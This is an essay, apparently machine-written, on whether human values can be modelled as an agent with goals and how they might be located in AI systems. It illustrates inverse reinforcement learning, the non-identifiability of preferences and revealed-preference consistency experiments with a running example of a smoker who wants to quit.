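# Whether human values can be modelled as an agent with goals, and how they can be located in AI systems

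## What the two questions ask

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act reliably in accordance with human values. This requires a description of what people want that is exact enough to train a machine on. Most alignment researchers borrow that description from economics and decision theory, which model a person as an agent with goals. The agent has beliefs about the world, prefers some outcomes to others, and chooses the actions it expects to best satisfy those preferences. An AI that could work out a person's goals could help that person reach them.

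This plan raises two questions. The first is whether the agent-with-goals model describes people, and the second is whether a trained AI model holds a concept of human values that researchers could identify and use. The second question is pressing because of a problem with the plan. If people do not fit the agent-with-goals model, a machine that infers their goals from their conduct may infer the wrong ones. But a system trained on a vast body of human writing might already have learned what people mean by kindness or health, and engineers could then point to those concepts instead of spelling them out.

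Answering one question does not settle the other. An AI model could contain a useful concept of human values even if nothing in a human brain corresponds to a goal, just as sailors steered by constellations for centuries although the stars in them are mostly unrelated. People could also turn out to be textbook maximisers while the models trained on their writing contained no usable information about what they maximise.

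### The usual target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) documents that the target is normally expressed mathematically as a utility function or a reward function attributed to a person. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers the reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, starts from people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Engineers fit a reward function to those judgements and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly.

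Both methods need a rule that connects what a person wants with what she chooses. The most common one, Boltzmann rationality, is

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that she makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The rule allows for mistakes, but only random ones. It assumes that the person acts effectively to get what she wants, an assumption that *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) states for inverse reinforcement learning in general.

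In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how far the field relies on this target. They read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that 82% used preferences to stand in for values and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. The sample leans towards these approaches because it was drawn from papers citing four influential works, most of them on training from human feedback, a method that maximises a fitted reward by design. The figures therefore represent the mainstream of the field fairly well, but its margins less well.

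### The terms, on one example

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Suppose she says one evening that she wants to quit, and then lights a cigarette.

| Term | Meaning | In the smoker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | A pull towards something, which the person may or may not endorse | The craving for this cigarette; also the wish to be free of cravings |
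| Goal | An outcome that a person sets out to bring about | To have stopped by the end of the year |
| Value | A general standard by which a person judges outcomes and forms goals | Health; keeping her word |
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another | Smoking above not smoking, at this moment |
| Utility function | A rule that gives every outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers | 10 for the cigarette, 30 for easier breathing later |
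| Reward function | A rule that gives a number to each state or action, and from which a learner learns | Plus 2 for relief from craving, minus 1 for coughing |

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 172 alignment papers published up to November 2023 and found that the papers used values, goals and preferences interchangeably for what an AI should align with. Where papers defined value alignment, the definitions were "diverse and often shallow". One person coded the papers, so the grouping of themes is somewhat subjective. The initial screening favoured papers that attempted a definition, so definitions are probably even less careful in the wider literature. Smart and colleagues, using a different sample, report that 79% of papers neither defined nor described values. Their raters agreed on that item only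 about three times in four, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

McKinlay and colleagues propose an order among the terms, with values as the most general. In a particular situation, values give rise to goals, and preferences then rank the options based on both. Inferring the value behind a goal is hard because several values can lead to the same goal. The smoker's goal of quitting could come from a concern for health, from thrift or from a promise to her daughter, and each calls for different help. For example, free cigarettes would address a concern about money but not one about health.

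*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) distinguishes revealed preferences, which show in what people choose, from ideal preferences, which people would have if they were rational and well informed. The smoker's lit cigarette is evidence of her revealed preferences. What she says is evidence of a third thing, her professed values, which may match her ideal preferences or only what she thinks is respectable.

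Evans and colleagues show how a single utility function could produce both her statement and her smoking, without her lying or being confused about what she wants. They use hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the utility of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply she discounts the future. This example uses the numbers in the table, sets k to 1, and assumes that the easier breathing arrives five weeks after the cigarette she forgoes. When the cigarette is in her hand, it counts for 10 and the breathing for 30/6, or 5, so she smokes. When the cigarette is thirty weeks away, it counts for 10/31, about 0.32, and the breathing for 30/36, about 0.83, so she sincerely prefers to abstain. She will keep that preference until the cigarette is a week and a half away.

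The planner is the part that turns her utilities into behaviour, with all its biases and limits. An observer who allows only for random error will ignore her planner's bias, see her smoke day after day, and conclude that she values smoking more than her health. The observer will also correctly predict that she will smoke again. As Evans and colleagues point out, a model can predict such a person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values.

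A reward function, unlike a utility function, scores single moments, and the value of a whole stretch of life is the sum of those scores. This suits a learner, which gets a signal at each step, but it handles some human concerns badly. Suppose the smoker promised her daughter last month that she would stop. Tonight's cigarette breaks that promise, but a reward function that scores tonight alone can't account for this unless the description of tonight includes the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give promise-keeping as a standard example of this limit, which utility functions over whole histories avoid.

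Neither kind of function contains her reasons. "Health" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, whereas a utility of 30 records only that she ranks something highly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* similarly argues that simple utility functions hide how some values follow from others. Someone who knows that the smoker wants to see her grandchildren grow up can guess that she would also welcome a cancer screening, although she has never chosen one.

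### Three readings of "people are agents with goals"

The sentence "people are agents with goals" can make three different claims, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The most modest reading is the as-if reading, that a person's choices fit some utility function, whatever happens in the brain. Its support is mathematical. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, some utility function represents them. A pattern of choice that no utility function can match would count against this reading. If the smoker takes gum over a patch, a patch over a cigarette and a cigarette over gum, no function fits her choices, because gum would need a higher utility than itself. A gap in her preferences would also count against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democratic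 country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedoms. She may prefer neither and yet not find them equally good, but a utility function has to give one country a higher number or both the same number.

The as-if reading can also become too easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her purchases fit a utility function in which she prefers apples. They fit equally well with one that assigns the value 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases, but that function predicts nothing. Even the smoker's cycle disappears if "gum when the alternative is a patch" counts as a different outcome from "gum when the alternative is a cigarette". A test therefore has to define the outcomes in advance.

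On the mechanism reading, the brain stores goals or values and computes actions from them. The utility function then generates preferences instead of only summarising them. Smart and colleagues describe, and reject, a strong version in which each individual computes a single utility function in the brain. Two findings would count against the mechanism reading. The first is an action that persists after the person has stopped wanting its outcome. If the smoker has a throat infection and finds tonight's cigarette disgusting, but still lights one at the bus stop because she always does, then the bus stop explains the act better than any goal does. The act is a habit, because a goal-directed action would have changed when she stopped wanting the cigarette. The second is a failure to detect, in recordings of brain activity, any quantity that behaves like a stored value and helps to determine the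 choice.

Success for the as-if reading would not show that the brain computes values. A person with well-tuned habits might choose with perfect consistency without computing any values, while a brain that did compute them, but noisily, would produce inconsistent choices. There is also dispute over where in the mind values sit, and over whether the "values" people believe they are discovering in themselves refer to anything. *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought* raises the latter question.

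The interpretive reading locates goals in an observer's description of a person rather than in the person's brain. It holds that people understand and predict one another by describing each other's goals, and that this works well enough. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, a term from Daniel Dennett. Evans and colleagues found an example in an experiment with 120 participants. One of the two maps in the experiment showed a character who set off towards a vegetarian café but ended up in a doughnut shop. Participants had already seen evidence that the character preferred the café, and they gave their highest ratings to the explanation that the character had yielded to temptation, above simply liking doughnuts or wanting variety. People evidently do ascribe goals that seem to contradict a person's behaviour.

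Some writers think there is nothing beyond the interpretive reading. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Charlie Steiner's essay *Humans aren't agents* makes the point with a thermostat, which we say wants the house at a certain temperature. If the vents to the upper floor are blocked, the thermostat does nothing to clear them and behaves as if it wanted only the ground floor warm. Steiner sees no fact about which of the two it really wanted, and he thinks the same is true of people. In the environment of our ancestors, he would have acted like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When offered Doritos, he acts like someone who wants tasty things, and after an injection of heroin, like someone who wants more heroin. At each step, the observer has to replace some talk of goals, first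 with talk of taste and then with talk of chemistry.

These examples also suggest that the interpretive reading would lose support if goal descriptions failed in new surroundings, or if a rival description without goals predicted people better with no more effort. The rivals do poorly on effort. A commenter on Steiner's essay observes that anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random chess player, because he wants to win and plays well, without being able to predict one of his moves. The interpretive reading is more vulnerable in new surroundings. Rohin Shah, in the discussion under *Grokking the intentional stance*, asked why a system whose behaviour can be predicted from goals in every case observed so far should stay predictable that way in different cases. He was speaking of AI systems, but the question applies equally to people. It matters most in alignment, since a powerful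 AI could put people in circumstances nobody has lived in. Steiner concedes that his stories about human desires could fail in such circumstances.

### What the question about machines asks

If Steiner is right, an AI has to learn how people describe people, because it cannot find a person's wants in the physical facts alone. *The AI is the model* explains the difficulty using the idea of an AI's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. An AI that predicts the world as well as it can might describe it as atoms, and nobody knows how to write "she wants to quit" as a state of atoms. Whether systems trained on human text have learned human descriptions of people anyway depends on what is inside them.

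A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on many examples until the model predicts text well. The model is learned in the sense that engineers chose the training procedure but nobody wrote the rules it ended up with. When the model processes a sentence, each stage of the calculation produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which change with the text while the parameters stay fixed. Just as a list of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space, a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called the activation space. A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each number in the list. If the activations are (2, 1, −1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2, which measures how far the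 activations lie along that direction. If the result is high whenever a text concerns ambition and success, and low otherwise, the direction tracks achievement. Researchers can then try to read it with simple classifiers (probes) or push the activations along it (steering).

The question about machines has three parts. The first is whether the model represents human values at all. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought it plausible that language models approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, because models learn the roles that words play by imitating human text. They also judged the models of that time to be poor stand-ins for human reasoning, though several generations of systems have followed since. Fluent talk about health is weak evidence either way. It would be better evidence if the model learned of the smoker's promise to her daughter and then changed its predictions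 about what kinds of help she would later appreciate.

To identify the representation, researchers have to distinguish between what people value, what they say they value, and what they approve of when asked. A model may track all three. They agree in most texts, so a direction that fits one will fit the others. Researchers can tell which one a direction follows only by testing it on cases where the three differ, such as the smoker's.

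Can the representation be made to govern what the system does? A model that accurately represents why the smoker wants to quit could use that representation to help her, or to write the advertisement most likely to keep her smoking. Training on human feedback may tie a system's behaviour to its concept of human values without anyone having located that concept. It may equally tie it to a concept of what raters approve of, and the system's behaviour will look the same as long as the two concepts favour the same actions.

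## What behaviour alone can reveal about goals

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function a person is maximising when her behaviour is already optimal. The method needs a model of her situation, which lists the states she can be in, the actions open to her in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It starts from her policy, the rule that fixes what she does in every state, and works back to the reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to a policy that scores well on it.

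### Many reward functions for one rational person

Behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function, even for someone who never makes a mistake. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest case, a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for it, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell dealt with such trivial solutions by searching for a reward function on which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives, but other reward functions that fit the behaviour are harder to rule out.

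Suppose the smoker from the previous section is perfectly rational. After work she either goes straight home or walks to a kiosk, where she can smoke or leave without smoking. Here are two reward functions for her evening.

| Move | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the kiosk | −1 | 2 |
| Smoke at the kiosk | 3 | 0 |
| Leave the kiosk without smoking | 0 | −3 |
| Go straight home | 0 | 0 |

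Under both functions, an evening with a cigarette totals 2, a wasted trip to the kiosk −1, and going straight home 0, so she walks to the kiosk and smokes under either one. Under A she dislikes the walk and likes the cigarette, while under B she enjoys the walk and smokes only to avoid the misery of leaving without a cigarette.

B is simply A with a bonus of 3 for reaching the kiosk, which she pays back whenever she leaves it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of this problem in economics and machine learning, give the general rule:

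r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here r(s, a) is the original reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, γ is the discount factor, and h is any function that gives each state a number. Every choice of h produces another reward function with the same policy. In the example, γ is 1, and h is 3 at the kiosk and 0 elsewhere.

The difference matters once the world changes. If the kiosk closes for good and the walk is now just a longer way home, A predicts that she will stop going and B predicts that she will carry on. Rawat and Rust argue more generally that reward functions that fit all past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment. An AI assistant would often face this problem, because its help changes the environment.

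More observation can narrow the range of goals that fit a person's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that if a person chooses by a rule like Boltzmann rationality, researchers can largely recover her reward function by watching her act in two sufficiently different environments, such as with the kiosk open and with it closed. Researchers can also assume one unknown and infer another. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players receive a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferred what the players believed about where to serve. Both methods assume that the person pursues her reward effectively and that some utility function fits her choices. Choice experiments test the second assumption directly.

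### When the planner is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the person is effective. They describe her with two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into her policy π, so that p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her more would add nothing.

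Armstrong and Mindermann first show that any reward function fits the smoker's behaviour. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs exactly what she does. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they then show that whatever a machine built to help her does, some reward function consistent with all the evidence makes its conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible conduct. For example, hiding her cigarettes helps her if she wants to quit and harms her if she wants to smoke, and we can't tell which she wants from her behaviour without assumptions about her planner.

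Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Most of the paper is an argument that this preference, known as Occam's razor, would not rule out a planner that ignores its reward function, even though such a planner looks contrived. It begins with three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing. To apply them to the smoker, suppose she smokes on the balcony after dinner, never smokes in the car with her daughter, and tells her doctor she wants to quit.

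| Pair | Reward function | Planner | The smoker on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to smoke on the balcony, abstain in the car and utter the words "I want to quit", and she always gets what she wants |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | She hates doing all three and always does what she hates |
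| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and outputs her behaviour | She wants nothing, and her conduct is a collection of reflexes |

An assistant that accepted the greedy pair would leave her as she is. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop her from doing anything she now does, and if it accepted the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything.

The next step measures how simple these pairs are. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair that fits the smoker contains her whole policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each degenerate pair, on the other hand, consists of that program plus a few extra lines. If K stands for complexity,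 and c₁ and c₂ for the lengths of short conversion routines, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(any fitting pair) + c₁ + c₂

So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.

A sensible pair of planner and utilities also has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. The previous section gave the smoker a utility of 10 for the cigarette and 30 for easier breathing, with a planner that discounts the future hyperbolically. If the utilities become −10 and −30, and the planner reverses every sign before it discounts, she behaves the same way. The program grows by little more than two minus signs, but it now describes a woman who wants neither to smoke nor to breathe easily, and who consistently acts against her own wishes.

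Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of her departures from rationality are biases and how large each bias is. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to contain such details. They offer this step as a conjecture, since a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would already solve most of the problem.

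### How much depends on the measure of simplicity

The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. Suppose the mechanism reading is true and the smoker's brain does contain a reward function and a planner. The sensible pair might then be the shortest program for her behaviour, but by the inequality above, the degenerate pairs would be nearly as short. Simplicity would therefore not clearly exclude the degenerate pairs, although it would no longer favour them.

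A defender of Occam's razor could reply that small differences in length matter, because the standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program. If the conversion routines took 20 bits, a degenerate pair would be about a million times less probable than the sensible one. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed in which the single symbol 0 encodes the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions are short, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The defender also has to choose a language, and it must be one that gives sensible accounts of people short programs. Choosing it requires a prior view of which accounts are sensible.

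Other changes to the complexity measure don't help much. An appendix to the paper extends the result to measures that also count running time, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs this requires a planner that can read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because the greedy pair has a trivial planner and the indifferent pair has a trivial reward function.

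Evidence from inside the person is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, have judged from his manner that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it is different, so someone who could inspect the calculation could tell them apart. However, that person would have to know which quantity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and quantities in a brain aren't labelled.

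### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any method for inferring goals needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, and they compare this with David Hume's claim that facts alone never establish what ought to be. For the smoker, one assumption could be that regret marks a mistake, so an action she regularly regrets is evidence of a flaw in her planner rather than of what her reward function values. Another could be that her calm statements are better evidence of her goals than what she does during a craving. An economist who reads preferences directly from choices assumes the opposite, and no fact about the smoker's behaviour refutes either view.

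If a system shows people manipulative adverts and then sees them buy the product, it may conclude that they like the product. To conclude instead that the adverts overrode their preferences, it has to assume that what they wanted stayed the same while their ability to pursue it got worse. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues that methods which use behaviour alone inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

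Strong assumptions can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report that researchers at Google fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Most travellers know what they want from a route and roughly how to get it, so treating them as nearly rational probably introduces little error. The smoker is a harder case because her bias affects her choices in the same direction every evening.

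### Inferring biases and preferences together

One approach allows for biases but restricts which ones are possible. Evans and colleagues built a model that considers many possible people, each with certain beliefs, certain utilities, a rate of random error and a degree of hyperbolic discounting. Naive discounters expect to keep their present priorities, while sophisticated ones foresee that they will give in to temptation and plan around it. A naive smoker might buy a full packet intending to smoke one cigarette, whereas a sophisticated one would keep none at home. The model calculates how probable the observed actions would be for each person, then uses Bayes' rule to rank the possible people.

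The model infers a range of explanations, each combining a belief with a desire. If a character walks past a closed noodle shop and ends up in a vegetarian café, the model allows that he may have wanted the café, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop had closed. If he believed the shop was open, his route is most plausible when he also likes noodles a lot, but if he did not believe it, his route is no evidence of how much he likes them.

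Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In one experiment, 50 participants saw a character choose a doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnut visits. A version without temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts. Of the participants, 54% thought he preferred the café. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but for 27 people out of 50 a 95% margin is about 14 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, it suggests that many people consider more than how often someone chose each option.

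In another experiment, 71 participants wrote their own explanations of a character's route without knowing what he believed. The researchers compared their answers with four kinds of explanation that the model could score. The same three kinds ranked highest for the participants and the model, but with only four kinds to rank, this shows only that the same kind came last in both rankings.

The model escapes the degenerate pairs because its list of possible people contains no anti-greedy or indifferent planners. That restriction is its normative assumption.

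Even with the right list, behaviour would not fully reveal a person's goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts the future. In its example, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the later benefit is worth 30. A hyperbolic discounter who divides the second value by 2 and the third by 3 values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, the exercise counts in full and the benefit counts for half, which gives −16 + 15 = −1, so exercising no longer looks worthwhile. A naive agent buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy it, while a resolute agent, who keeps to her first plan, buys it and exercises.

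Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where episodes have a fixed maximum length, each reward function for a person who discounts inconsistently over time has an alternative that produces identical behaviour. Someone who discounts consistently would act differently under the two reward functions. An assistant therefore could not work out from a gym member's behaviour what she would choose without this bias, even with unlimited data. Background knowledge about what people want from exercise might still make one of the reward functions far more plausible.

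Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list of biases, since nobody knows them all. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, then used it to infer the rewards from behaviour. The data came from simulated demonstrators in small grid mazes with seven rewarded squares. Some demonstrators were optimal and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a version that made random errors. Because of the impossibility result, the researchers still had to assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes, and either that its true rewards are known in some mazes or that it is close to optimal. To score each method, they planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plans obtained.

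| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that it makes only random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with true rewards known in some mazes | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither aid | 2.6% |

Learning the demonstrators' biases worked better than making the wrong assumption about them. The results in the last row come close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Without either aid, the method recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrators wanted, yet it predicted their moves better than the version that started from an optimal planner. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves in new mazes, against 63.6% for that version. The pattern was the same for the naive, sophisticated and short-sighted demonstrators.

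Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gains because a neural network plans imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation earned 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that knew some of the rewards. But the exact method earned only 8.7% when the same demonstrator also made random errors. All of these scores required knowing the demonstrators' true rewards, which the researchers had written themselves for the simulation but would not have for real people.

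### People infer goals all the time

Yet people constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Someone who sees the smoker walk past her usual kiosk to a pharmacy doesn't seriously consider that she might be anti-greedy. If behaviour reveals so little about goals, this everyday skill needs an explanation.

Psychologists have modelled how people infer mental states from behaviour as inverse planning, a method that Evans and colleagues credit to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, an observer has an internal model of how a roughly rational person perceives, plans and acts, and reasons backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires that probably caused it. A single action can change the observer's conclusions. The article reports that inverse planning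 models can closely match the inferences people draw about others' beliefs, preferences, costs and habits.

People begin to infer goals from behaviour early in life. In *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014) showed 40 fifteen-month-old infants a video in which an actor either grasped an object or brushed it with the back of her hand. They then changed parts of the scene and used an eye-tracker to record where the infants looked in anticipation. The infants predicted her next action from her goal after the grasp but not after the ambiguous brush, and these goal-based predictions took extra time. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes experiments in which eighteen-month-olds who had watched an adult fail at a task carried out the act the adult had apparently intended. In related experiments, adults pulled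 apart a barbell-shaped toy with their hands, and children whose version was too large to grip found another way, such as clamping one end between their knees.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people have this skill, and infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. The infant studies fit this well, but they don't establish that the assumptions are inborn, because infants can learn a good deal in fifteen months.

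None of these experiments tests whether the inferred goals are correct. In the map experiments, the character had no wishes and only followed a route that the researchers had drawn. The adults who failed in front of the infants were presumably failing on purpose, so the infants inferred the goal the adults were acting out. The findings therefore support the interpretive reading, that people understand one another through goals, but are not evidence for or against the as-if and mechanism readings.

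Goals also let us predict behaviour from limited evidence, which further supports the interpretive reading. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything the smoker would ever do, but real observers see a few evenings and have to guess the rest. A greedy pair built from those evenings doesn't predict what she would do on holiday, whereas "she wants to quit but gives in when cigarettes are at hand" does. This is a good reason to describe people by goals, but it doesn't show that the goals are the true ones, because anyone could copy the prediction into a new greedy pair that fits equally well.

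The shared assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An AI that took its normative assumptions from people would therefore reach different conclusions about the smoker depending on who it learned from and how they were asked.

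## Choice experiments on whether people maximise one utility function

Methods that infer a person's utility function from her behaviour assume that she has one. Economists can test this assumption using her choices alone, without knowing what the function looks like. Their approach, revealed preference, starts from the inference that someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another likes the basket she bought at least as much.

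### Testing for a utility function without knowing it

Suppose the smoker has €10 a week to spend on nicotine gum and patches. In the first week a pack of gum costs €2 and a patch €1, and she buys 4 packs and 2 patches. In the second week a pack of gum costs €1 and a patch €2, and she buys 2 packs and 4 patches. Each basket costs €10 in the week she buys it and would have cost €8 in the other week. So in each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had €2 left for more gum or patches, but she didn't. If more gum and more patches are always better, no utility function fits both choices.

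The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this check to any number of purchases. Basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if she bought A when she could afford B, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. GARP then requires that A cost at least as much as B when she bought B. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function that rises with every good fits all of them.

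A single slip is enough to break GARP, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, define it, the CCEI is the largest number e between 0 and 1 for which some utility function U satisfies

U(xₜ) ≥ U(x) for every basket x with pₜ · x ≤ e · pₜ · xₜ

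Here xₜ is the basket she bought at prices pₜ. When e is 1, her purchase has to be at least as good as everything she could afford. When e is 0.9, it only has to be at least as good as baskets that cost at least 10% less. The smoker's choices still conflict at 0.9, because the €8 basket falls within a reduced budget of €9. At 0.8 the other basket costs exactly the reduced budget, and a function that rates the two baskets equally fits both purchases. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8, which economists interpret as wasting up to 20% of her money. A trader could collect this waste, €4 of the €20 she spends, by buying each basket in the week it costs €8 and selling it to her for €10 in the other week.

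### Consistency in a national sample

The test can reveal inconsistent choices only when budgets cross, meaning that the person could have afforded each of two baskets when they bought the other. If the smoker's income rose every week while prices stayed the same, any purchases would pass. In the working paper *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2010, final version 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues note that real incomes and prices seldom produce such crossings, so they set the prices themselves. Their participants came from the CentERpanel, a representative sample of more than 2,000 Dutch-speaking households. Each participant saw a series of budget lines with different prices on a computer screen and, for each line, divided money between two risky assets.

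The average CCEI was 0.881, so participants wasted up to about 12% of their earnings on average through inconsistent choices. Of the participants, 45.2% scored above 0.95, a conventional threshold for near-consistency, and 22.8% of that group (roughly a tenth of the whole sample) had no violations. Choi and colleagues compared the scores with those of simulated people whose preferences shifted slightly at random. Many participants' violations were small enough to attribute to a "trembling hand", meaning small random errors. Others were much less consistent, and older participants wasted up to 5.1 percentage points more of their earnings than young ones.

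More consistent choices also went with greater wealth. Households had 15 to 19% more wealth if the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after adjusting for income and household structure. Adjusting for risk tolerance as well barely changed the estimate. This suggests that the score measures something that matters outside the experiment, but the data are correlational, and another trait, such as ease with numbers, could explain both the consistent choices and the savings.

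### The same people in the laboratory and the supermarket

If consistency is a general ability to serve one's goals, people who show it in one setting should show it in another. Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Of 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years, 1,055 made 22 decisions in an experiment. In each decision, they divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The researchers then calculated two consistency scores for each person, one from these decisions and one from their monthly purchases of meat and vegetables.

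The two scores were uncorrelated, and three alternatives to the CCEI gave the same result. Another 302 customers completed three laboratory tasks on risk, dividing money with someone else and choosing food, and their scores were moderately correlated across the tasks. Within the supermarket, scores for different kinds of food and for different periods were only weakly to moderately correlated.

The missing correlation doesn't directly refute the claim that people maximise one utility function. If they did so without error, everyone would score 1 in both settings and there would be no differences to correlate. The scores measure departures from maximisation, which seem to depend more on the setting than on the person. Chen and colleagues found that season, time of day and discounts affected consistency in the supermarket, while practice, rules of thumb and cognitive ability affected it in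 the experiment.

Poor measurement may explain some of the result. A shopper may buy for a whole family, or buy some of her meat elsewhere. Such noise would hide a real correlation. Supermarket choices were indeed more random than experimental ones, and the correlations within the supermarket rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about the form of people's preferences. But the correlation between laboratory and supermarket stayed near zero.

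These findings make it harder to infer people's goals from their behaviour. The Boltzmann rule uses a single number, β, to describe how reliably a person chooses what she wants, but the findings suggest that a β estimated from her investments would poorly predict her reliability when shopping. An observer could estimate a separate β for each setting, but would then have to decide which differences between settings reflect her reliability and which reflect what she wants.

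### Gaps and cycles

A person can violate GARP without making a mistake, for at least two reasons. Her preferences may be intransitive, like the smoker's cycle of gum, patch and cigarette. Or they may be incomplete, meaning that she cannot rank some pairs of options and, if she has to choose, may take one option today and the other tomorrow.

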